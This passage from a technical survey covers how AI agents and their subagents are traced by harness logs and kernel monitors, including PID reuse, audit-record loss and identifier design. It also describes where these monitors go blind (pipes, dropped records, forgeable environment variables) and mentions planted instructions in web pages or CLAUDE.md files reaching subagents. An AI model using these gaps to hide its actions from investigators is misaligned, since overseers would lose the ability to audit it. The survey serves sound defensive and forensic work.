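Agent-Warden deals with effects outside the process family, though not with the meaning of what the agent was doing. Cui and colleagues begin by marking the agent's process, and the kernel part of the monitor spreads the mark by four rules:

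1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. A marked process that writes to a regular file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked.

If an event carries influence from object *u* to object *v*, the update is simply:

new mark of *v* = old mark of *v* OR mark of *u*

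The mark is either present or absent. The monitor also sends each edge to an ordinary program, which builds the graph.

In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started launched `cat` to read the renamed file, and later wrote to its own log. The agent's Langfuse trace contained none of the monitoring script's activity, because nothing had passed a trace identifier through the file. Agent-Warden had attached its mark to the file's inode, which the renaming left unchanged, so it connected the agent to `cat` by the third rule and to the monitoring script by the fourth.

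Cui and colleagues built two versions of the monitor, one that stores marks in a table indexed by PID and one that attaches them to the kernel's own process and file objects. Each version reproduced the full chain in 30 of 30 runs on both an x86-64 and an ARM64 machine. The workload was designed to produce this chain, so the result shows that the software follows its rules reliably but provides little evidence of how much of a real agent's activity the rules would cover.

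On a synthetic workload that repeatedly created processes and handled files, both versions slowed the ARM64 machine by 3.5 percent. On the x86-64 machine, the average slowdowns were 0.2 and 1.1 percent, each smaller than its standard deviation, so the true slowdown there may be close to zero.

The monitor does not follow data through pipes, shared memory, memory-mapped files or network connections. Marks on files disappear at a reboot, and may disappear earlier if the kernel drops its copy of the inode to free memory. The rules can also mark too much. A parent becomes marked when its child exits, even if it ignored everything the child produced. If the original parent has already exited, the mark may reach an unrelated system process.

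In the running example, Agent-Warden could connect process 4100 to C's shell, the shell to its file, and the file to E, but it could not show that the shell belonged to C.

*AgentLoupe* describes a system that tries to combine the two approaches. The system gives each exchange with the model its own label, keeps the label in the kernel, and passes it on through processes, threads, files and sockets, with an average slowdown below 8 percent. These labels could connect E's file to a particular model response. But labels that follow threads would separate B from C only if the harness ran the two on different threads, and JavaScript programs commonly handle many conversations on one thread.

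### When is one layer enough?

The harness's record is enough for questions about how people use agents. Elastic wanted to know which outside tool servers its agents connected to, and a kernel log would have been a poor way to find out. Hooks in the harness revealed more than 300 servers, 86 percent of which had only one or two users.

Kernel hooks are enough when each agent has its own process and the goal is to record what it did to the machine. They are also the better choice when the harness may be compromised.

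If several agents share a process and their effects continue outside it, an investigator needs both records and an identifier that appears in each. The simplest place for the identifier may be the shell's starting environment. Hi-Fi already records this environment, so if the harness set a variable there to C's identifier, the kernel-level entry for the shell would include it. In the `npm test` example, shells 501 and 502 would have different values, so the investigator would not need their timing to tell them apart. The investigator could then follow the kernel's file edges from C's shell to E.

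Such a variable is only as reliable as the harness that sets it, and a program further down the tree could change it before starting another process. The most trustworthy entry is therefore the one for the shell that the harness started directly.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that stores explicit links from a model call to the tool, system call and resource involved. The runtime also checks for missing links and reports them, which is more useful to an investigator than a confident guess about the connection. The links and checks cover only activity inside the runtime.

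When nobody can modify the harness, matching by time and content is still worthwhile, but the log should keep every plausible match. For shell 502, it should list both B and C.

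## How can the parents of very short-lived processes be recorded?

An environment variable can link a shell to agent C only if something records the shell before it exits, and a shell that runs one quick command may last 20 milliseconds. A monitor can take snapshots by reading the kernel's table of running processes at intervals, or it can collect an event stream, in which the kernel records each process creation, program start and exit.

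### The chance of catching a 20-millisecond shell

Suppose a monitor reads the process table once every *T* seconds, and a process that lives for *d* seconds starts at a random moment. The process appears in a snapshot only if it starts during the last *d* seconds before a reading. Those moments make up *d* out of every *T* seconds, so when *d* is less than *T*:

chance of appearing in a snapshot = *d* / *T*

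A process that lives at least as long as the interval between readings, *T*, always appears in a snapshot. With one reading per second, a 20-millisecond shell has a 2 percent chance of appearing. If an agent runs 1,000 such shells in a day, the snapshots will include about 20 of them. In the coding session that Sysdig captured, 64 programs started in ten seconds, and this monitor would have taken only about ten snapshots in that time. Reading the process table 50 times a second would catch every 20-millisecond shell, but it would take 50 times as many readings and could still miss shorter processes.

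The formula assumes random timing. A short job that a scheduler starts exactly on the minute could appear in every snapshot or in none, depending on at what point in the second the monitor reads the table.

Missing one process can also break the ancestry of another. Suppose process 4100 starts shell 620. The shell starts program 621 in the background after 10 milliseconds and exits 10 milliseconds later. Program 621 runs for an hour and appears in thousands of snapshots, but by the first of them the kernel has already given it a new parent, often process 1.

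| Source | Ancestry of program 621 |
|---|---|
| What happened | 4100 → 620 → 621 |
| Nearly every snapshot | 1 → 621 |

A snapshot shows both links only if it falls in the 10 milliseconds when 620 and 621 both exist, so the chance is 1 percent. A snapshot from the first 10 milliseconds would show that 4100 started 620, but nothing would connect 620 with 621. An investigator who later found 621 sending data to an outside address could not trace it back to the harness.

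An event stream avoids this problem because the kernel can record the parent and child at the moment of creation, however briefly either runs afterwards. Some monitors lose part of this advantage because they take the PID from the event and then look up the command line in the process table, where a very short-lived process may no longer have an entry.

### Why event streams lose records

In Linux's audit system, the kernel puts records in a queue, and an ordinary program called `auditd` writes them to disk. The queue has a fixed limit. If other programs generate records faster than `auditd` can write them, the queue fills, and the kernel has to discard records or make those programs wait.

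According to the Linux manual page *auditctl(8)*, the audit queue holds up to 64 records by default, and the default wait when it is full is 60 seconds. If the queue is still full after that, the kernel can ignore the loss, print a warning or deliberately crash the machine. It prints a warning by default, though the manual suggests that crashing is probably the better setting for secure environments.

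Grubb (2006) warned in *audit_set_backlog_limit* that a burst of activity could overrun the default queue, and Tenable's *6.3.1.4 Ensure audit_backlog_limit is sufficient* recommends a limit of at least 8,192 records. A larger queue helps with bursts but not with a sustained overload. If 1,000 more records arrive each second than `auditd` can write, a queue of 64 records fills in 0.064 seconds and a queue of 8,192 fills in about eight seconds.

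Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, measured how much data several recorders lose on two benchmarks. One is a script that repeatedly runs `/bin/echo`, which is close to the problem here because almost all of its processes are very short-lived. The other imitates the file activity of a mail server. They ran both on a two-core laptop processor, then added pauses until each recorder could keep up.

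| Recorder | Loss at full speed | Slowdown at which it kept up |
|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | None, because it slowed the benchmarks itself | About 5 times (`echo`), 8 times (mail) |
| sysdig | Some | About 3 times |
| CamFlow | About 66% of file creations and deletions (mail) | 8 times (`echo`), 16 times (mail) |
| ProvBPF | About 98% of file creations and deletions (mail) | About 100 times just to capture a significant share |

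ProvBPF is an eBPF-based version of CamFlow's approach. The comparison isn't entirely even, because ProvBPF and CamFlow ran inside a virtual machine and the other two didn't.

CamFlow's low published overheads may partly reflect dropped events. When Sekar and colleagues ran the mail benchmark without pauses, they measured roughly the slowdown that CamFlow's developers had reported, but CamFlow was dropping most of the events at the time. A recorder's overhead can be low partly because it misses events, so an overhead figure is of little use without the loss rate.

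### How eAudit keeps up

eAudit, the recorder that Sekar and colleagues built, lost nothing on any of seven benchmarks on a 12-core machine. One of these made about 17 million system calls a second. On the same machine, sysdig lost over 95 percent of records in the worst case.

Most of the improvement comes from sending records in batches. On that machine, it takes about 0.8 microseconds to put an item in the queue that all the processors share, and 2.9 microseconds to wake the program that reads it. Doing both for every system call costs 3.7 microseconds, which limits the recorder to a few hundred thousand calls a second. eAudit collects 100 records on each processor before queueing them together, and wakes the reader once for every eight batches. The cost per call is then:

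0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / 800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds

The records are also small, averaging 17 bytes on the mail benchmark, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for Linux audit.

Batching leaves recent records in memory, where a crash would destroy them. eAudit therefore sends each `execve` record immediately and batches at most eight records of process creations or exits. It holds no record in a batch for longer than about 16 milliseconds. This seems a sensible compromise for lineage, since losing the record of one process creation can do more harm than losing one of a thousand reads from the same file.

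On the `echo` script, eAudit used 5 percent as much processor time as the script itself, while sysdig used 57 percent and Linux audit 118 percent. eAudit increased completion times by more than 5 percent, with an average rise of 18 percent across all seven benchmarks, or 5.8 percent without the three that Sekar and colleagues designed to make system calls as fast as possible. They were testing their own system, but they chose workloads that were hard for it.

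eAudit records no more than 32 arguments and environment variables when a program starts. If a harness puts C's identifier in the environment of a shell that has many other variables, the identifier could be missing from the record.

Another way to prevent loss is to generate fewer records. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, found that Linux audit spends most of its time transferring and writing records. They changed the kernel to discard redundant records, such as repeated reads of the same file for the same task. Over a month on five machines, this kept an average of 11 percent of the records, and the slowdown from auditing fell from over 40 percent to under 15 percent.

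The reduction removed few process records. Ma and colleagues had to keep 89 percent of the records from the Bash shell, because most concerned processes and each new process added information. Removing repeated reads still helps lineage recording indirectly if read and process records share a queue.

If an investigator needs only the process tree, the recorder can leave out reads and writes. Sekar and colleagues configured Linux audit and sysdig to record 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write, so the loss rates they measured are probably much higher than those of a process-only recorder. But a process-only recorder could not have connected process 412 to process 305 in the six-event log, because the only link between them was a file.

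### How to tell that records are missing

A lost record is less harmful if the investigator knows it is missing. The usual way to reveal losses is to number the records. If a log skips from record 8842 to record 8845, two are missing. Apple's *es_message_t* lists two such numbers for each message that macOS sends to security software. WithSecure's *MacOS Endpoint Security Framework (ESF)* explains that an analyst can use gaps in the numbers to detect when the system has silently dropped messages.

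Numbering can reveal lost records only if each record gets its number before the point where the system might drop it. In about 2020, Bruzenak, a Linux audit user, wrote on the project's mailing list that the kernel reported between 119 and 330 lost records after each restart, even though he had set the queue limit to 8,192. He cleared the logs, restarted and found 515 events, numbered from 1 to 515 without a gap. The kernel may have dropped the missing records before numbering them. Whatever the cause, the unbroken sequence did not prove that the log was complete, and he knew of the loss only because the kernel keeps a separate count of lost records.

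Losing records from the end of a log doesn't leave a gap in the numbering either. If a machine crashes after record 9000 and loses 8998 to 9000, the log stops at 8997. A recorder can limit the uncertainty about how many records were lost by periodically saving the latest number, preferably on another machine.

Snapshots are useful here because they come from the process table, not from the stream. Suppose recording starts at 09:00 and the monitor takes a snapshot at 09:05.

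| Process | In the stream | In the snapshot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4100 | No start | Running since 08:40 | Older than the recording |
| 710 | Start at 09:02, no end | Running | Nothing missing |
| 733 | Start at 09:03, no end | Absent | End record lost |
| 748 | No start | Running since 09:04 | Start record lost |
| 752, which ran for 20 ms | Neither start nor end | Absent | No sign that it existed |

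In the last case, only a gap in the numbering or a count of lost records could show that anything happened, and neither would identify process 752. The snapshot can show a parent for process 748, but it may not be the original parent.

The first row is the reason to take a snapshot when recording begins. Inam and colleagues point out that someone has to set up audit logging in advance, whereas an investigator can copy a disk or a machine's memory afterwards. They add that recorders using the kernel's security hooks can trace all activity back to the first process because they start early enough, while recorders that depend on an ordinary program cannot.

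Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used data from users of two commercial security services to test five research systems for detecting intrusions (*How Far Should We Need to Go*). They found that attackers may break into a machine before anyone installs such a system. An initial snapshot would at least include the attackers' running processes, but it could not show how they got in.

The monitor should start the stream before it takes the snapshot. Otherwise, a process that starts between the two could appear in neither. This order makes some processes appear in both, but duplicates are much easier to fix than missing records.

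A snapshot can also help a program recover after it misses events in a stream. Linux uses a channel called Netlink to send events to ordinary programs. According to a 2021 mailing-list message, *[PATCH resend] netlink.7*, when a broadcast overflows a program's queue, the kernel drops all further events until the program has emptied it. The usual remedy is to ask the kernel for a full list of the current state. A larger queue can make matters worse, because the program takes longer to empty it and loses every event in the meantime.

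### Recording the start and end of an agent

Like a process listing, a list of active agents is a snapshot, so it can miss short-lived agents. If subagent B runs for eight seconds and a monitor lists the active agents once a minute, the chance that B appears in a list is 8 / 60, or about 13 percent. If B starts subagent D and then ends, the next list may include D without showing what started it.

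A stream of start and end records can preserve more of the ancestry. D's start record can permanently name B as its parent, even though the kernel gives D a new parent when B exits. If B's own start record is missing, the investigator still learns from D's record that B existed and knows what to look for.

The harness should save the start record before it sends the subagent's first request to the model. Waiting until the first command would be too late, because some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers while answering a request. At a minimum, the record needs:

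- the new instance's identifier and that of the instance that started it
- the start time and the process or remote service where it will run
- the written brief, or the exact point in the parent's history from which the harness copied the context

The last item is hard to recover later because the parent's history keeps growing and the harness may shorten it. Totals such as the number of tokens used can go in the end record.

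"Save" here means that the record is on disk or that a separate recorder has confirmed receiving it. This is hard to guarantee for system calls. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that existing audit systems logged too slowly to produce entries for the vast majority of attack events. Agents start far less often than system calls occur. A harness might start a few dozen subagents in an hour, and a model's response usually takes seconds, so nobody is likely to notice a few milliseconds spent writing to disk.

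A harness can therefore wait for the record to be written before it starts a subagent, and refuse to start the subagent if the write fails. Elastic made the opposite choice for tool calls in Cursor. Refusing does mean that a full disk would prevent any new subagents from starting. An organisation that can't accept this could let them start anyway, but it should count the failed writes somewhere else.

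If the harness writes the start record before launching the subagent and crashes just after the write, the log contains the start of a subagent that never did anything. A start without an end could also mean that the subagent is still running, that it stopped when its process crashed, or that the end record was lost. An investigator therefore can't assume that the subagent finished normally, or that it stopped at its last recorded action.

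Other records can narrow the possibilities. Suppose that C has a start record at 10:00:00 and a last recorded command at 10:04:10, but no end record. The kernel recorded the exit of process 4100 at 10:09:30. C must therefore have stopped running in that process between 10:04:10 and 10:09:30, and it could have caused anything the process did during that time.

Process 4100 could do no work after it exited, but the subagent may have continued elsewhere. A saved conversation may have resumed in another process, so the investigator should search for later records with C's identifier. If the subagent was running on another company's service, the local process could exit without stopping it, and only the service's records could show when the subagent ended.

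## Which identifiers stay unique after an instance has ended?

A lineage record stays useful only if each identifier in it still refers to one process or agent when somebody reads it, perhaps months later. PIDs don't meet this requirement because the kernel reuses old numbers for new processes. Agent identifiers can also fail to meet it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their length.

### How soon Linux reuses a PID

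Linux assigns PIDs in ascending order. After it reaches the highest one, it gives the next process the lowest free number, according to Red Hat's *What are the possible effects of setting the pid.max value too high*. Debian's manual page *proc_sys_kernel.5* gives a default limit of 32,768 and, on 64-bit systems, a maximum of 2²² (4,194,304).

If a machine created 6.4 processes a second all day, the rate at which programs started in Sysdig's captured session, the numbering would wrap around after:

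32,768 / 6.4 = 5,120 seconds, or about 85 minutes

4,194,304 / 6.4 = 655,360 seconds, or about 7.6 days

Threads use numbers from the same range, so a real machine could wrap around sooner. systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, includes a settings file that raises the limit to its maximum "to make PID collisions less likely". The file gives the kernel's default as 2¹⁶ instead of 32,768, so it's worth checking the setting on each machine. Even at the maximum, a 90-day log would contain almost 12 rounds of the same numbers at 6.4 creations a second.

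### How a child gets the wrong parent

Suppose that the machine has the default limit and that agent C's shell has PID 900.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Process 4100, the harness, creates process 900, a shell |
| 10:00 | Process 900 creates process 901, which keeps running |
| 10:00 | Process 900 exits |
| 11:25 | Process 350, a backup service, creates a new process 900 |
| 11:26 | The new process 900 creates process 1284 |

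At 11:30, an investigator uses a monitor to trace where process 901 came from. If the monitor keeps one entry per PID, it finds 900 as the parent and then looks up 900, which now belongs to the backup service. It therefore reports the ancestry as 350 → 900 → 901 instead of 4100 → 900 → 901, and the investigator may waste time examining the backup service.

Agent Assembly's *aa-ebpf 0.0.1-alpha.9*, an early release of a monitor for "agent process families", stores ancestry this way and has a function that removes a process's entry at exit. With the log above, a search from 901 would therefore find no ancestors between 10:00 and 11:25, and the wrong ones afterwards. The code saves a time with each entry but doesn't use it in the search. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the version of Agent-Warden that indexes its marks by PID also has to handle reuse carefully.

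A complete log in time order is enough to avoid the mistake, because the parent of 901 must be the process that held number 900 at 10:00. But recorders lose events. If the creation at 11:25 were missing, process 1284 would seem to be a child of C's shell, though the shell's exit record would show that this was impossible.

### Identifiers that operating systems and monitors provide

Several better identifiers exist, and they differ mainly in how far their uniqueness extends.

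| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it is unique | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, start time and boot identifier | The Linux kernel supplies the parts and a recorder joins them | Across machines and restarts | Rounded start times, copied virtual machines |
| Sysmon process GUID | Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool | One Windows domain | Tools other than Sysmon don't have it |
| Windows process start key | The Windows kernel | One machine, including across restarts | Two machines can use the same key |
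| macOS PID and PID version | The macOS kernel | One machine until it restarts | A restart, or a recorder that ignores the version |
| Linux process descriptor number | The Linux kernel, from version 6.9 | One machine until it restarts | A restart, an older kernel, a 32-bit system |
| Entity identifier in the Elastic Common Schema | The tool that produces the log | Depends on the tool | Two tools can give one process different values |

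A recorder that identifies processes by PID and start time also needs the boot identifier, a random value that Linux generates each time it starts. Linux measures a process's start time in clock ticks since boot, according to the Linux man page *proc_pid_stat(5)*, so a service that starts at almost the same point after each reboot may get the same PID and start time.

Navin P (2021), in *pid start time and new display field in proc pid stat*, objected that a PID and start time together are not strictly unique, because the start time is rounded to ticks. In his example a tick lasts 4 milliseconds. With the default limit of 32,768 PIDs, an accidental duplicate would normally require the kernel to go through all of them within one tick, which is unrealistic because it means starting about 8 million processes a second. A more likely problem is that one tool saves the start time in ticks and another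 in nanoseconds, so their identifiers for the same process don't match.

*Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) describes Sysmon's process GUID as unique across a domain, a group of Windows machines under common management. Its purpose is to let investigators connect events even when Windows reuses PIDs. Windows doesn't store the GUID. According to the community guide *Process Events*, Sysmon generates it while logging, so matching a Sysmon record to another tool's record still depends on the PID and the time.

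In *Structure of process GUIDs used in Sysmon ETW events*, McCormack (2021) worked out most of the GUID's structure from examples. He found part of the machine's identifier, the creation time in seconds, and what seemed to be a count of processes since Sysmon's driver started. He couldn't explain the remaining 32 bits. He wanted Microsoft to publish a fixed structure, which would let other tools calculate the same value.

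**Windows start keys** avoid that problem because any driver can request them from the kernel. Microsoft documents the key as a 64-bit value "unique across boot sessions", available from Windows 10 version 1703. Windows can also attach it to event traces. Graeber calls it "locally unique" in *Get-ProcessStartKey*, so a company that collects logs from many machines should store a machine identifier with it.

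On macOS, the kernel identifies a process by an audit token, which contains the PID and a PID version number. The version number changes when the kernel creates a process and when a process loads another program. A single process can therefore have several versions, and a recorder that treats each version as a new process will split its history.

A Linux process file descriptor is a reference that one running program holds to another process. Kerrisk (2019), in *For review*, explains that a program which sends a stop signal to a PID may reach an unrelated process if the kernel has reused the number. A descriptor always refers to the original process, but it's no use in a log because it has meaning only inside the program that holds it.

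Poettering, a Linux developer, pointed out that since Linux 6.9 each descriptor has had an inode number that is unique for as long as a 64-bit system runs. Shepherd (2024), in *[PATCH v2 0/3] pidfs*, notes that inode numbers can repeat on 32-bit systems, which have room for only half of the 64-bit value. A reader commented on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, that a descriptor a program gets by opening a directory in `/proc` is of a different type, and its inode number can't identify the process.

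A harness could save this number next to C's identifier whenever C starts a shell, then match the shell exactly to any kernel-level record that includes the number. This would work even for a shell that lasts 20 milliseconds, because the kernel normally holds an exited child's PID until the parent collects the exit status. According to Debian's manual, this fails if the harness has told the kernel not to keep entries for exited children, or if another part of the harness collects the status first.

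The Elastic Common Schema is a standard set of field names for logs. Its field `process.entity_id` can hold a Sysmon GUID, a random value or a hash of several details. The shared name makes searching easier, but it doesn't make values from different tools comparable.

### How long should an agent's identifier be?

A kernel can avoid duplicates by counting, because it creates every process on its machine. Agents start on many machines and on other companies' services, which share no counter. The simplest solution is for each harness to generate random identifiers long enough that a duplicate is very unlikely.

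If *n* instances choose independently from *N* possible values, they form about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/*N* chance of matching. So:

expected number of matching pairs ≈ *n*² / 2*N*

For 100,000 instances with 32-bit identifiers, *N* is 2³², about 4.29 billion:

100,000² / (2 × 2³²) ≈ 1.2

If 100,000 instances each receive a random 32-bit identifier, the chance of at least one match is about 69 percent. A standard random UUID has 128 bits, of which six are fixed and 122 are random. Among 100,000 of these, the expected number of matches is about 9 × 10⁻²⁸, which is negligible. On Linux, reading the file `/proc/sys/kernel/random/uuid` returns a new random UUID each time.

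A tool can lose this protection by shortening identifiers for display. The first eight characters of a UUID contain only 32 bits, so among 2,900 instances the chance that at least two share the same eight characters is about 1 in 1,000. The stored record should keep the full value.

Two Codex sessions could easily contain the same readable subagent path, such as `/root/schema_audit`, so identifying a subagent requires both the path and the session's identifier.

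### Conversation, session, run and instance

A long random identifier can still be ambiguous if a harness uses it for several things. Products use the four terms below inconsistently, but an investigator needs to distinguish the things they refer to.

| Identifier | What it refers to | When a new one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A saved history of messages | When a history begins or splits |
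| Session | A period in which a harness has the conversation open | Each time a harness opens it |
| Run | One request and all the work that agents do for it | With each new request |
| Instance | One agent with its own context, from start to end | Each time an agent starts or resumes |

Keeping the same ID when a subagent resumes, as Claude Code does, is convenient for the user but can mislead an investigator. Suppose C has the identifier `c17` on Monday and leaves a program running in the background, with `c17` in its environment. On Tuesday, C resumes as `c17` in another process and reads a web page with planted instructions. The background program then deletes a file.

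The program started before C read the web page, even though the identifier and the time both point to Tuesday's C, and so to the page. The kernel's log may still connect the program to Monday's process, but an investigator who uses only the agent identifier will look in the wrong context.

Reusing the identifier also hides missing records. If the end record from Monday and the start record from Tuesday are both missing, the log appears to show one agent that worked for two days. With separate instance identifiers, the same log would show that each instance lacks a record.

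When a conversation resumes, the system should issue a new instance identifier, keep the conversation identifier, and record which instance came before. A user can then find the whole conversation under one identifier, and an investigator can still distinguish the instance that ran on Monday from the one that resumed the conversation on Tuesday.

### When a snapshot produces two copies

A snapshot of a virtual machine is a saved copy of its disk, memory and processor state. Suppose agent D's container runs in a virtual machine, and a service takes a snapshot of that machine and later starts two machines from it. Both contain D halfway through the same task, with the same agent identifier, boot identifier, PID and process start time, so even the longest identifier in the earlier table doesn't distinguish the two copies of D.

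New identifiers can match as well. A software random-number generator calculates each value from a state in memory, and the snapshot has copied that state. If both copies of D start a subagent, their harnesses may give the two subagents the same random UUID. The estimate of 9 × 10⁻²⁸ doesn't apply here because it assumes that the UUIDs are chosen independently.

If D's harness had numbered its records up to 5,000 before the snapshot, both copies would continue with 5,001. A central log that treats records with the same agent and number as duplicates could then discard the records of everything one copy did.

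Neither copy can detect the problem from its own memory, because the two memories are identical. The service that restores the snapshot can detect it, so that service should give each copy a new instance identifier before letting it continue, and record which snapshot and instance the copy came from. The harness should also reseed its random-number generator. Some virtual-machine software signals a restore to the operating system, which can then reseed the kernel's generator, but this doesn't replace identifiers that D already holds or reseed a separate generator inside the harness.

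Keeping the old identifiers is sometimes deliberate. CS50's *pid_namespaces* manual page describes a feature that lets an administrator suspend a Linux container, move it to another machine and resume it with the same PIDs. This causes no confusion while only one copy continues. But a saved copy can always be started again, so it's safer to issue a new instance identifier at every restore. A service can avoid part of the problem by taking its snapshot before the harness creates any agents.

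### Knowing who is using an identifier

A unique identifier shows which instance a record is about, but doesn't prove that the instance wrote the record or took the action. Any program that learns C's identifier can pass it to its own child processes. A longer identifier is harder to guess, but a program doesn't need to guess an identifier it can read in logs.

The macOS audit token is better evidence because the kernel attaches it to a message and the sender can't choose its contents. Suppose a service accepts requests only from a trusted program and checks the sender by PID. A hostile program could send a request and then immediately load the trusted program into its own process. The PID would stay the same, so a service that checked after the switch would find the trusted program and accept the request. The PID version would change, so the service could detect the switch by comparing the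 current version with the one in the token.

No kernel can provide such a token for B or C, because both run inside process 4100. The harness could sign each agent's records with a secret key, so that an investigator could check that they came from a program holding the key. A single key for the whole harness would prove only that process 4100 wrote the record. Separate keys for B and C would add little if code working for one agent could read the other's key from their shared memory. A snapshot copies the keys with the rest of memory, so the service that issues new identifiers after a restore must also replace the keys.

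## How far do fork, exec and threads describe branching agents?

In the running example, A starts B with a written brief and branches C from a copy of A's own context. Unix similarly lets a new process begin with everything its parent had or with a fresh program and a few arguments, and several system calls cover the cases in between. These options are a useful guide to what an agent record needs, though none fits agents exactly.

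### What each operation copies

`fork` creates a child process that has a copy of its parent's memory and continues from the same point in the code. The call returns 0 in the child and the child's PID in the parent, so each process can tell which one it is. If the parent has several threads, the child gets a copy of only the thread that called `fork`.

Parent and child share the same physical memory pages until one of them writes to a page, at which point the kernel copies that page. This technique is called copy-on-write.

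`exec`, which loads a different program into the same process, discards the old memory.

| Operation | Memory | Program | PID | Open files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fork` | Copied | Same | New | Child gets references to the same files |
| `exec` | Replaced | New | Same | Stay open unless marked to close |
| `clone` | Caller chooses to share or copy | Same | New, unless the caller asks for a thread | Caller chooses to share or copy |
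| Starting a thread | Shared | Same | Same, with a separate thread number | Shared |
| Direct spawn | Fresh | New | New | Caller can specify changes |

Linux uses `clone` to create both processes and threads. Direct spawning creates a process and loads its program in one call, as `posix_spawn` does on Unix-like systems and `CreateProcess` does on Windows.

### Is copying everything a good default?

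*A fork() in the road* (Baumann et al., 2019) argues that `fork` was a clever shortcut for the machines of the 1970s and that operating systems should abandon it. The paper's security objection is the most relevant to agents. The child inherits everything by default, including open files and any secrets in memory, and the programmer has to remember to remove whatever it doesn't need. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task requires.

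Copied state can also be wrong for the child. Suppose one thread has locked the memory allocator when another calls `fork`. The child's copy of the lock is still locked, but the thread that would have released it was not copied. The first time the child tries to allocate memory, it waits forever.

`fork` also has advantages, several of which Baumann and colleagues describe. It takes no arguments, whereas `CreateProcess` takes ten parameters and many optional flags. Between `fork` and `exec`, a shell can use ordinary system calls to redirect the child's output or reduce its permissions. `posix_spawn` doesn't yet support some of these adjustments, such as moving the child into an isolated namespace. Other programs rely on the copy itself. Android starts apps by forking a process that has already done the common setup, and the Redis database forks to save a consistent snapshot while the original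 process continues.

Reactions to the paper were mixed. LWN's *Microsoft Research* (2019) remarked that its discussion of better alternatives was limited. On a Unix history mailing list, Cross (2019), in *Fork considered harmful*, disliked the paper's tone but found its substance largely right. Chiappa, replying in the same thread, thought both sides had good points and said he had often seen a growing system reach the stage where one mechanism with two jobs had to be split in two.

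`fork` both starts a process and copies the parent's state into it. Agent products often do these separately, so a lineage record needs to separate them too.

### Context forks and written briefs

A context fork is the closest match to `fork`. Anthropic says that a forked subagent in Claude Code has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. As on Android, forking avoids repeating setup work, because the parent has already read the relevant files. Recent versions let the model start a fork on its own by default, so an investigator can't assume that a subagent began with a fresh context.

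The objection about inheritance also applies here. If A read a password before the copy, C has it too, even if C's task doesn't require it. The harness could remove the password after copying the history and before sending the first request to the model, which is comparable to the gap between `fork` and `exec`.

Forking an agent copies its conversation but not its files. *Session Management*, which documents a third-party library for Claude Code, warns that a forked agent's edits are visible to any session working in the same directory. Parent and child processes also share a disk after `fork`. Claude Code can give a fork its own worktree to keep its edits separate.

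B's start is more like a direct spawn, with the brief in place of command-line arguments. But a briefed subagent usually receives more than the brief. Anthropic lists these other parts of its starting context:

- a system prompt from the subagent's own definition, with details of the environment
- the project's standing instructions, in files named `CLAUDE.md`
- a summary of the repository's current state
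- the full text of any skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) that the definition names
- in some cases, a list of other agents it can message

A planted instruction in `CLAUDE.md` could reach A and B separately without appearing in A's brief to B, so an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the brief still has to check the other text B received. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip `CLAUDE.md` files and the repository summary, so two subagents given the same brief can start with different contexts. The safest record would store the complete text of B's first request.

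### Changing the model and sharing a memory

Changing the model within a session only partly resembles `exec`. Both keep an identifier while replacing what runs under it, but `exec` discards the old program's memory. A model switch keeps the conversation, so the new model can act on a plan that the old one wrote.

Such switches can happen without a user asking for each one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes a setting that uses an Opus model for planning and a Sonnet model to carry out the plan. Claude Code can also move a session to a fallback model when a safety classifier flags a request. Neither event creates an agent, so the lineage graph doesn't need a new edge. The record for the existing instance should give the time of the change and the old and new models. It should record a change of system prompt in the same way, including the new text.

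Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, is closer to `exec` in that it discards most of the working memory. But the summary is written from the old history, so an instruction planted there can survive in shortened form.

Agents that share a memory store loosely resemble threads. Threads read and write shared memory directly, and a kernel log misses those accesses. Agents usually have separate contexts and use the store through tool calls, which the harness can log. If agent B saves a note and agent C later retrieves it, the log can include both the write and the read. If C never retrieves the note, its presence in the store is no evidence that it influenced C.

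B and C share the memory of process 4100, and their contexts stay separate only because the harness includes the right history in each model request.

### Resuming one session twice

Suppose a user saves agent A's session on Monday and opens it twice on Tuesday. Both new processes start from the same saved state, but `fork` describes this imperfectly, because the original process may have ended hours earlier and neither new process started the other.

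Anthropic's *Manage sessions* says Claude Code users can resume a copy of a session, which gets a new session ID and leaves the original intact. Warp, another maker of agent software, also lets users fork a conversation and continue both versions. If a user resumes the same Claude Code session in two terminals without making a copy, messages from both go into one transcript. A later reader could mistake the two diverging conversations for one agent repeatedly changing course.

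Each continuation needs its own instance identifier, as restored virtual machines do, and a record of where it left the shared history. It also may not start as an exact copy. If Claude Code compacted the session earlier, a resumed session loads the summary and later messages, but not the messages that the summary replaced. The resumed session usually keeps the same model but doesn't restore some launch options, including some that determine which outside tools are available. It also doesn't rerun a tool call that was in progress when the old process ended.

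When *Agent libOS* forks an agent from a checkpoint, any permission revoked since the checkpoint stays revoked. This is sensible, because a plain copy of the old state would restore the permission.

### Branches that commit or disappear

Context forks copy a conversation, but an agent that tries three fixes at once also needs three copies of the files. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose an operating-system feature for this called a branch context. It combines a separate view of the files with a group of processes and works in three steps:

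1. The parent's files become read-only, and the system creates several branches from them.
2. Each branch changes its own view. The first time it modifies a file, the system copies the whole file into that branch's storage.
3. The first branch to commit has its changes applied to the parent. The others can no longer commit.

A branch can also abort, which discards its file changes, or create branches of its own.

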